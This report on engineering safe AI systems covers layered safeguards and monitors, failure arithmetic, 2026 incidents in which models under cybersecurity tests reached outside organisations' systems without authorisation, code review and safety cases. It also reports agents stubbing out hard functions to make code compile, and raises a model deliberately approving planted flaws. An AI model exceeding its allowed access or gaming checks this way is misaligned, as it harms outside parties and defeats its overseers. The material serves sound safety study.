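Bloomfield and Rushby think the right approach depends largely on how much of a system is conventional engineering and how much is AI. They describe a continuum from systems where AI only perceives the surroundings to systems where it does everything.

| System | How engineers can check the AI |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car with much conventional engineering | Thoroughly verified ordinary code, or different AI where the check itself needs perception |
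| A system built for one purpose, such as logistics | External checks designed around the known hazards of that purpose |
| A language model in a thin layer of ordinary software | Mostly other AI, though ordinary code can check the results of some tasks |
| A general model with tools, used for programming or research | With difficulty, because people often can't specify a correct result in advance |

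A system that works as intended can still be dangerous, for instance if a criminal uses it to find software vulnerabilities. Checking the model's answers for errors would not help prevent such misuse.

The ratio is a useful guide, but engineers should apply it to each hazard separately. For example, a coding agent is in the last row of the table, but engineers can still use the methods in the first row to protect backups from it.

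In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) model such layers on nuclear plants, where separate control, limitation and shutdown systems keep the reactor running normally, bring it back within limits when it drifts, and stop it. The shutdown system can be the simplest because it never has to produce electricity.

Lu and Bengio also put several layers around an AI. A supervisory model predicts the consequences of a proposed action, and other checks examine whether the agent has permission and the right target. The harness can allow the action, impose more controls, ask for another plan, refer the decision to a person, or trigger a safe fallback. A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent can't influence it through that channel. The monitor can't intervene directly and reports to a person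 or an outside control mechanism.

Suppose an agent proposes to install a software patch. The supervisory model estimates a 90% chance that the patch will fix the fault and a 2% chance that it will interrupt an essential service. If the organisation allows at most a 1% chance of interruption, the harness refers the patch to an engineer.

Both pairs of researchers want controls outside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby would rely on these instead of alignment, but Lu and Bengio also want a more trustworthy supervisory model. Training would never reward this model for the effects of its predictions, which they argue removes its incentive to manipulate people. It could still be wrong, however. The monitor in Simplex is verified code, but nobody can verify that the 2% in the example is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby require an AI checker to be "demonstrably more reliable" than the system it checks,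 and Lu and Bengio's short paper has no experiments that could demonstrate this.

Lu and Bengio also let the system boundary move, so that a model and its safeguards can count as one component of a larger system with its own safeguards. This works if the inner system has a contract that states its assumptions. If it is only labeled "assured", the engineers of the larger system won't know what they have to provide.

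### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each of two safeguards misses 5% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Reliability engineers adjust this with the beta-factor model, where β is the share of each safeguard's misses that come from a cause common to both. If p is the miss rate of each safeguard, the chance that both miss is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

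The first term covers common causes, which make both safeguards fail together, and the second covers the remaining, independent misses. With p = 5% and β = 20%, the result is 1% + 0.16%, or about 1.2%. Out of 100,000 dangerous actions, about 1,160 get through instead of 250.

| Change | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| None (two safeguards, p = 5%, β = 20%) | 1.16% |
| Add a third safeguard with the same common causes | 1.01% |
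| Halve β to 10% | 0.70% |
| Halve p to 2.5% | 0.54% |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind can never reduce the share of dangerous actions that get through to less than βp, which is 1% here. Improving the existing safeguards or making them less alike works better. Even if only 5% of the misses have a common cause, nearly twice as many dangerous actions get through as would if all misses were independent.

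Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long records of failures. Developers of AI safeguards have much shorter records, and retraining a model makes its old record less relevant. They can run both safeguards on the same dangerous actions and count the misses they share. If each safeguard misses 500 of 10,000 actions, the expected number of shared misses is about 25 if the failures are independent and 116 if β is 20%. A count near 116 would refute independence, but a count near 25 would support it only for actions like those in the test.

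Two safeguards can also fail together without any common defect. Suppose 90% of dangerous actions are easy to recognise and both safeguards catch all of them. The remaining 10% are hard, and each safeguard misses half of them at random. Each then misses 5% of all dangerous actions, but both miss a quarter of the hard cases, or 2.5% of the total. This is ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all dangerous actions. Similar models are likely to find the same cases hard, especially if they learned from much of the same data, and the problem will not show up in a test with too few hard cases.

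Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying failure rates "simplistic" and argue that nobody can validate the independence this assumes. They also don't count guardrails inside a model as independent of it, since both depend on the same weights.

Nobody is likely to show that two similar models fail independently, so a developer should measure how often they fail together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates. If none of 1,200 randomly chosen dangerous actions gets past both models, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 0.25% of such actions would. A stronger design would combine safeguards that work differently, such as access controls, a fixed list of allowed commands and a learned monitor. These safeguards can still fail from a common cause. For example, one sampling bug in the serving software could disable two learned filters.

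### Boundaries that nobody had checked

In 2026, AI developers and testers found that models in cybersecurity tests had reached real computer systems outside the tests. In each case, people had relied on a boundary that was weaker than they thought.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment provided by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic believed the environment had no internet access and told its models so, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. Models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic found all three in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

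In contract terms, Anthropic's tests assumed isolation, and nobody had confirmed that Irregular's environment guaranteed it. Anthropic wrote that carefully checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both firms could also have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. This made containment far more important. In the arithmetic above, switching off one of two safeguards raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 1.2% to 5%. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but it has not published a test of that claim.

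OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment run by Irregular, an outside tester. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. Competing companies that hire the same tester can therefore have a common failure domain, even if they share no code.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access to make a test more realistic. It told them which simulated networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet, so the boundary depended partly on the agents inferring a rule. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection. It considers the lack of instructions on internet use a possible contributing cause.

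OpenAI's own incident, in July, involved the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had relied on a test environment without direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). Lu and Bengio add that supposedly separate test sessions shared an internal service, which put them in one failure domain. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The protection a monitor provides depends on how staff respond to its alerts. If it detects 95% of dangerous events and staff act in time on 60% of its alerts, the two together stop 57%.

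Both companies have since paused some of their work temporarily and changed what happens after an alert. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued unless someone decided to end it. Anthropic's new system scans a model's actions as it works, blocks apparent attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also applied the principle of least privilege to its network by cutting off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

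The boundaries between organisations have changed more slowly. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned new rules for outside testers. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on a test's scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. But it later wrote that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment "of this severity", and it added a deliberately misconfigured test to its evaluations. Both accounts can be true, because a sealed environment would have contained the models, and better-behaved models would have done less harm without one.

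Automatic stops can also cause problems. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it has an 18% chance of needlessly stopping a run of 200 actions. That wastes some computing time in a test, but in the hospital's live booking service it could leave a database change half finished. Engineers would therefore have to make sure the agent can stop safely at any step before they let a monitor stop it automatically.

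## Changing a large codebase without breaking it

The barriers and monitors in the last section are software too, and people and AI agents keep changing them. A change to the hospital's checker, or to something the checker depends on, could remove its protection without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore put several steps between the idea for a change and its release to all users, so they find most faults while few people are exposed to them.

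### One change, from proposal to release

Suppose an engineer wants to save money by having the harness shorten long tool results before it sends them to the model. She writes the code on a branch, which is a separate copy of the codebase. She then opens a pull request, where she asks her colleagues to accept the change and they can see the diff, a list of the lines she added and removed. If they accept it, she merges the change into the main copy, which the team uses to build its releases.

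| Step | What happens | A fault it could catch here |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A colleague reads the diff | The harness keeps the start of each result, but error messages usually come at the end |
| Automated tests | Programs run the new code and compare the results with the expected ones | The cut falls in the middle of a Chinese character and crashes the harness |
| Model evaluations | The model attempts a fixed set of tasks with the new harness | The model repeats searches because it no longer sees all the results |
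| Staged rollout | 1% of users get the change, then 10%, then everyone | One customer's own monitoring program needs the full results |
| Waiting period | Engineers hold the change at one stage for several days | The harness saves every full result to disk and never deletes it, so the disk fills on the fourth day |
| Rollback | Engineers restore the previous version | None, but it limits the damage from faults that the other steps missed |

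Many of the automated tests are regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do. When an engineer fixes a bug, she adds a test that will fail if the bug returns. Code review is the only step where someone is likely to ask whether a change is a good idea, or whether another team should know about it.

Engineers call the first small group in a staged rollout a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* says they need a way to deploy the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether it is good or bad, and a release process that acts on the result. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 0.2% of them fail, and the canary handles 1% of the traffic. Engineers expect about 20 failures a day in the canary, give or take four or five. If the change doubles the failure rate, they will see about 40 and can stop the rollout within a day. If it raises the rate by a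 tenth, they will see about 22, which is within the normal daily variation. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 will appear in the canary about once every ten days, so engineers would have to wait a month for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

They also need a fair comparison, ideally with similar machines running the old version at the same time. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update to a large fleet of machines with AI chips. After six days, the automation halted the rollout because too many machines in one zone had restarted badly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, and the restart only made this visible. The team changed the check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy and finished the rollout nine days later.

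The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. Canary releases are likely to help less in AI clusters, because some faults there appear only when hundreds of chips communicate at full load, and a small pilot can miss them. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore first run each release for a few days on dedicated test machines.

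Two of their faults had passed every test of the separate components. In one case, new firmware lowered each chip's power limit, which made training steps 5% slower and caused a performance test of the whole system to fail. The firmware team had expected and accepted the slowdown, but nobody had told the test's owners. In the other case, a program collected data from each accelerator card into a fixed-size buffer and never cleared it between cards. When a new version roughly tripled the data per card, the buffer overflowed on the largest machines.

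How long engineers should wait at each stage depends on how slowly a fault builds up. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that an old version of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, leaked about 3 MB of memory each time it packaged a test project. A server with 8 GB to spare would run out after packaging the project about 2,700 times. At 20 times an hour, that would take more than five days, so a two-day wait would end before anything crashed, though a graph of memory use would already show the leak.

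Engineers also need to test rollback. Vashishtha and colleagues move their test machines to the new version and back 20 times over four days, because an old version of one component may not work with a new version of another. Some updates also change stored data in ways that the old version cannot read, as in the booking service. Engineers can introduce a new data format in two releases. The first reads both formats but still writes the old one. Once that release has proved stable, the second writes the new format. If the second goes wrong, engineers can return to the first without losing data.

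This caution also delays repairs. Vashishtha's fleet-wide releases take two weeks and reach the largest zones last. If attackers are already exploiting a hole in a filter, a two-week rollout of the fix would leave many servers vulnerable for most of that time. Developers therefore need a faster route for urgent safety fixes, and they should decide before an emergency which steps it may skip.

### Prompts, data and settings

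Version control software records each change to a set of files, who made it and when, and lets engineers restore any earlier state. Programmers routinely use it for code, but they have often been less careful with settings, or configuration. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, and configuration changes triggered 31%. Luu writes in *Reading postmortems* that configuration bugs are the most common cause he has seen of really bad outages. In an AI system, prompts are also configuration. Of Anthropic's three faults in 2026, one came from a default setting and another from a line in a prompt.

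An AI service's behaviour depends on its code, prompt, weights and settings together. Suppose a team tests version 41 of its code with version 7 of its prompt and whichever model its settings call "latest". A week later, "latest" points to new weights, so the running system is no longer the one the team tested. If users complain and the engineers restore version 40 of the code but keep the current prompt and weights, they will be running another untested combination.

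Engineers can prevent this with a manifest, a short file that lists the exact version of everything in a release. Weights and datasets are usually too large for version control tools designed for code, so the manifest records a hash of each one. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file gives a different hash. The team reviews, tests, releases and rolls back the whole manifest as a unit. If someone finds a fault in a data-cleaning script long after release, they can use the record of training data to look up which models were trained on the script's output. A company that rents its model from a supplier can roll back only as long as the supplier keeps the old version available.

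### A million combinations and eight tests

Many settings are on/off switches. Twenty switches have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and testing them all at one minute each would take about two years. Engineers who use combinatorial testing assume that most faults depend on only two or three settings, so they test every pair or triple of values instead of every full combination.

Twenty switches form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each pair can be off-off, off-on, on-off or on-on, which makes 760 pairs of values. A single test gives every switch a value and so covers 190 of the 760. Eight tests are enough to cover them all:

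- In the first test, every switch is off, which covers off-off for every pair.
- In the other seven tests, each switch is on in exactly four, and no two switches are on in the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is plenty for 20 switches.

Any two groups of four out of seven tests overlap, so any two switches are on together in at least one test. Since their groups differ, each is also on in some test where the other is off.

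Covering triples takes more tests. Twenty switches form 1,140 triples, each with eight possible combinations of values, for 9,120 combinations in all. If 69 tests were chosen at random, they would miss fewer than one combination on average, so some set of 69 tests must cover them all.

The eight tests still leave more than a million combinations untried. A fault that requires four particular values occurs in one combination in 16, so eight random tests would miss it about 60% of the time. A plan that guarantees only that every pair of values is tested could also miss three-way failures like those Zhang and colleagues found. The method also varies only the settings on its list, so it would not try leaving a session idle for an hour, for example, unless someone had included that.

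Combinatorial testing also assumes that one run shows whether a combination of settings works. But a single run can't show that a combination lowers a model's success rate from 70% to 67%.

### How many tasks reveal a small fall

To detect such a fall, engineers have to choose two error rates. A two-sided significance level of 5% means that if the versions are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the fall is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal distribution. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, and each version attempts its own independent tasks, the number of tasks per version is about

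n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary by chance. For a fall from 70% to 67%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.0009, or about 3,750 tasks per version. Running that many for each of the eight combinations above would take about 30,000 attempts.

The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall being detected. Detecting a fall of one point takes about 33,000 tasks per version, and half a point takes about 130,000. A team could therefore release ten changes that each lower the score by half a point, pass every test, and end up five points worse. Comparing each candidate with a release from several months ago, as well as with the latest one, would help reveal this drift.

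Paired tests need fewer tasks because both versions attempt the same ones. Some tasks are easy and some are hard, and with separate sets of tasks, one version may get more of the hard ones by chance. Pairing removes this source of variation. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, do nothing to show which version is better. If b is the share of tasks that only the old version solves and c is the share that only the new one solves, the number of tasks is about

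n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

Suppose that on 6.5% of tasks only the old version succeeds, and on 3.5% only the new version does. The difference is still three points, but about 860 tasks are now enough to detect it. The size of this reduction depends on how often the versions agree. If their results on the same task were unrelated, these shares would be 23.1% and 20.1%, and the formula would again give about 3,750 tasks.

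Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. A benchmark of 375 problems, each in ten wordings, may be little more informative than one with 375 tasks. A team that runs many evaluations also has to expect false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations, each at the 5% significance level, an unchanged system has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

### OpenAI's million-line repository

Engineers developed these practices when people wrote the code, which limited how much there was to check. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

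*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is OpenAI's account of an extreme case, a product with no hand-written code. Three engineers started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written about a million lines, including tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. By then the team had grown to seven, and hundreds of people inside the company had used the product. Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

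A million lines in 1,500 changes is about 670 lines per change, and each engineer averaged 3.5 changes a day. At ten seconds a line, an engineer would need six and a half hours a day to read all of that code. The team made human review optional and had other agents do most of the reviewing.

It relied instead on structural rules that software could enforce. Within each area of the product, code belongs to one of a fixed series of layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies may run in only one direction. Anything that many areas need, such as login, enters through a single interface. Linters, programs that check code without running it, reject violations, and their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix the code. Other rules limit file size and require code to check the format of data as it enters the system. Lopopolo observes that teams usually put off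 this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that it was necessary from the start with agents.

Agents also copied bad patterns that were already in the code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose fixes. People can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

The rules make it harder to create hidden dependencies like those on the data-tidying script described earlier. A linter can check that the billing code uses the right layer, but not that it charges the right amount. Lopopolo gives no defect counts and acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such a codebase will stay coherent over years.

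The team also let changes merge with few mandatory checks, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This is reasonable for an internal trial product, and Lopopolo says it would be irresponsible where output is low. But how easy a fault is to correct depends more on the damage it can do than on how fast agents write code. A faulty button is easy to fix, but a fault in reward code may already have changed the model's weights by the time someone finds it.

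### Porting Bun in 11 days

Claude Code runs on Bun, so a fault in Bun can affect Anthropic's customers. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic. His account is therefore another case of a company reporting on its own model.

Bun had 535,496 lines of code written in Zig, excluding comments, and had memory leaks and crashes. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such bugs. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, running up to 64 copies at a time. The port took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

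Before starting, he and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and he tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. Several kinds of checks followed:

- For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the diff, and their instructions told them to assume it was wrong.
- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which other copies of Claude divided up and corrected.
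- Bun's existing test suite had to pass on all six platforms. On Linux it contained over 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. It was written in TypeScript, so it worked on both versions without translation.
- Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, compared much of the old and new code himself, and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies.
- After the merge, Bun offered the new version as a canary release. It also went through 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous tests with machine-generated input.

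The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first translation took about two days, so most of the project was spent making the result work. Some copies of Claude interfered with each other's unfinished files, and others replaced difficult functions with empty ones to get the code to compile. Sumner changed their instructions each time, but he had to use operating-system limits to stop heavy tests from taking all the machine's resources.

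Claude Code switched to the new version in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that the new version no longer had.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, Bun's `assert` ran the expression inside it in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the expression from release builds, and in one place that expression also did necessary work, so a feature that worked in the test build broke in the release build that users had. In another case, a temporary value of 64 instead of 2,048 lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Engineers could have caught the first fault by testing that feature in the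 release build and the second by testing a large enough project.

The Bun port is strong evidence that AI can change a very large program quickly when there is a precise standard to check the result against. The old version served as a nearly complete specification, and it came with years of tests. A team that asks agents to build a new product has neither, and if the agents also write the tests, they may misunderstand the requirements in the same way in both the tests and the code.

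### What happens to review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary work at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

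| | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI accounts for only part of the doubling. When He and colleagues compared developers who started using AI with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave smaller gains that were not statistically significant, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

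For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it now had 310, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Of these, the number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers' revert rates did not rise after they started using AI. This is reassuring about code quality, but He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects and incidents. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change, and this may become less likely as fewer people read the code.

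In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools made 180% more commits (single recorded changes to code). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

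The researchers attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. If the two count equally at some stage, its output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code that arrives from the stage before, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The study mostly covers public projects and has little direct information about quality.

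Other studies of review have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than human ones, while those from four of the agents drew more comments. At He's company, however, AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Fast merging can mean that the code is good, that the task was easy, or that nobody looked closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that the number of human review comments per line of code fell as output rose in leading open-source AI projects.

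*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of 300 engineering leaders had seen an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. But the survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software. Large companies also have incidents without AI, so the figure does not show whether AI made them more common.

On this evidence, human review is not keeping pace. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may merge without human review. For example, an AI developer could let agents merge changes to an internal dashboard but require a person to read every change to filters, permissions, reward code or the release process.

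Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test people's understanding by choosing a piece of work and asking those responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. Work on that piece, and any release that depends on it, would stop until those responsible could explain it. The audits would sample the work instead of covering every change, so they could reveal a general loss of understanding but would miss most individual faults.

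### A reviewer from the same family

AI now does much of the reviewing, and in the Bun port, copies of the same model wrote and reviewed the code. A reviewer can still catch the author's mistakes because it has a different task and does not see the author's reasoning. In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to a library that would need it later, then freed it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer spotted the mistake.

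But identical copies also miss the same kinds of faults. Suppose a program contains 100 faults. Each copy of the model has a 90% chance of finding any one of 60 of these, and it can't find the other 40. The first copy finds about 54. A second adds about five, and further copies can add only about one more in total. A test suite that catches half of the remaining faults would then find about 20 more. In the Bun port, two reviewers checked every translated line and still missed regressions, though a human reviewer might have missed them too.

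*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. At any given moment, human-written pull requests were about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed them, while bot-written ones were about 21% less likely. These figures don't measure how many faults Copilot found.

A developer could use its own records to measure how useful a reviewer is. It would mix changes that later caused faults with sound ones, and give them all to a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code, a model from another company and an experienced engineer. It would then count the faults that each reviewer found and the others missed, and the false alarms each raised. This test would cover only accidental faults. If a model had learned to plant weaknesses in code, a copy of it might deliberately approve them.

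## Arguing from the evidence that the whole system is safe enough

A team that is ready to release a system may have hazard analyses, proofs, test results and records of a staged rollout, but someone still has to decide whether they justify the release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK's nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of cars and medical systems and builders of high-rises have since adopted them.

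*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case also needs a context, meaning the use, setting and versions it covers. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument.

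### A small case for an agent with limited permissions

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to tidy its booking records by merging duplicates and correcting misspelt names. The top claim is that, during a six-month trial, the agent will not cause any patient to miss treatment by damaging a booking. The context is one clinic, one version of the model and harness, and an account that can edit only bookings that are at least 48 hours away.

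The engineers don't claim that the agent never makes mistakes. They argue that staff will repair any damage before the appointment.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can edit only bookings at least 48 hours ahead | Tests of the access rule just inside and just outside the limit | Agent team |
| Software reports any damaged booking within 6 hours | Engineers damaged 3,000 bookings in a copy of the service, and the software reported every one in time | Monitoring team |
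| The agent cannot change the backups | A list of the accounts that can | Storage team |
| Staff can restore a booking within 24 hours of a report | Four practice restorations, the slowest of which took 9 hours | Storage team |

If all four subclaims hold, staff will have repaired any damage within 30 hours, which leaves at least 18 hours before the appointment.

A reviewer might notice that all four practice restorations took place on weekdays. On a weekend, a report could wait two days for someone to read it. This defeater means the evidence no longer supports the top claim, though the claim may still be true. The team could add weekend staff, or let the agent work only from Monday to Wednesday.

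The weakness in the subclaim about backups is harder to see. The agent's account is not on the storage team's list, but one of the agent's tools runs under a maintenance account that is. This makes the subclaim false, even though the storage team's list is accurate and the agent team has described its own account correctly. Neither team can detect the problem from its own records.

### What to recheck when one component changes

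In a modular safety case, each team argues for its own component and publishes the claims that other teams may rely on, along with the assumptions behind them. These work like the contracts described earlier. For example, the storage team could guarantee that no registered agent account can change the backups, assuming that agents and their tools use only registered accounts. The agent team would then have to show that this assumption holds, and would probably find the maintenance account while doing so.

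If the storage team buys new disks and shows that its guarantees still hold, the other teams don't need to change their arguments. But if the team moves the backups to cheaper storage and now promises restoration within 48 hours, repairs could take 54 hours in total. The top claim then fails, even though the storage system meets its new specification.

Changing the model could weaken the safety case, even though none of the four subclaims depends on how well the agent tidies records. A worse model might damage so many bookings that staff could not restore them all within 24 hours. A more capable model might find a password for another account, so the agent team would have to repeat the access tests with the new model. After any change, engineers need to recheck the changed component's evidence, every argument that relies on a guarantee the component no longer meets, and every assumption other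 teams have made about it. They also need to check whether the change has created a hazard that the case doesn't mention.

Feakins and colleagues object to some uses of this approach, such as a proposed separate "pretraining safety case", because the stages of development affect one another and a safety case is supposed to evaluate the system as a whole. But established practice also includes analysis of components, as they acknowledge. Modules are reasonable where a team can state a guarantee that others can use, as the storage team can. The objection is much stronger for pretraining, because nobody can state a guarantee about pretrained weights for the next stage to use.

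### Three million clean trials

Developers could try to avoid all this argument by simply testing the finished system many times. If the system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, engineers need three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would then need 4.7 million trials in total. The approximation is poor when there are very few trials, as with the clinic's four successful restorations. The exact calculation gives a true failure rate of up to 53% as compatible with those four successes.

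AI developers can run trials faster than most engineers can. If each trial takes five minutes, 1,000 copies of an agent can finish three million in a little over ten days. Making the trials representative is harder. If the tests leave out a kind of situation that makes up 0.1% of real use, the system could fail every time it occurs, which is 1,000 failures per million uses, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the problem. Repeats of the same task also don't count as independent trials.

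The count also goes back to zero when the model, system prompt or harness changes, since the trials tested the old system. Engineers can reuse the old results only if they have a separate argument that the change could not have raised the failure rate. Without that argument, a company that updates its model every two weeks would spend most of each cycle repeating the tests.

For a failure that would destroy an airliner, aircraft engineers commonly aim for an even stricter target of less than one in a billion flight hours. To show that a design meets this target, a test would need three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying.

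An argument about the system's structure can reduce the number of trials needed to reach the target. Suppose a checker examines every command from an agent, so that harm requires both a harmful command and a checker that lets it through. If the agent issues no harmful command in 3,000 trial tasks, engineers can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than one task in 1,000. If the checker then stops all of 3,000 harmful commands, they can be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million, after 6,000 trials instead of three million, and both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence. This calculation doesn't assume that the failures are independent, because the checker's miss rate is measured on harmful commands. But those commands have to resemble the ones the agent would issue, and the agent issued none in its trials, so the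 engineers have to guess what they would look like.

### What functional-safety standards require

Industries that cannot show by testing that a system is safe regulate how engineers build it. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a valve closing when pressure rises. IEC 61508 is the general standard for such electronic equipment, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. DO-178C covers aircraft software.

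IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and DO-178C all require more rigorous work where a failure would do more damage. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For equipment in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million. ISO 26262 sets the level by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. Brake failure on a motorway gets the highest level. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 26 for software whose failure would be minor, and none for software whose failure would not affect safety.

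The standards also require engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, a requirement might be that a program deletes a file only if a backup exists and an engineer has approved. One line of code implements this by checking both conditions. At the highest level of DO-178C, tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions true, one with only the backup missing and one with only the approval missing. Reviewers can also trace code back to its requirement, and if a line has none, they can ask why it is there.

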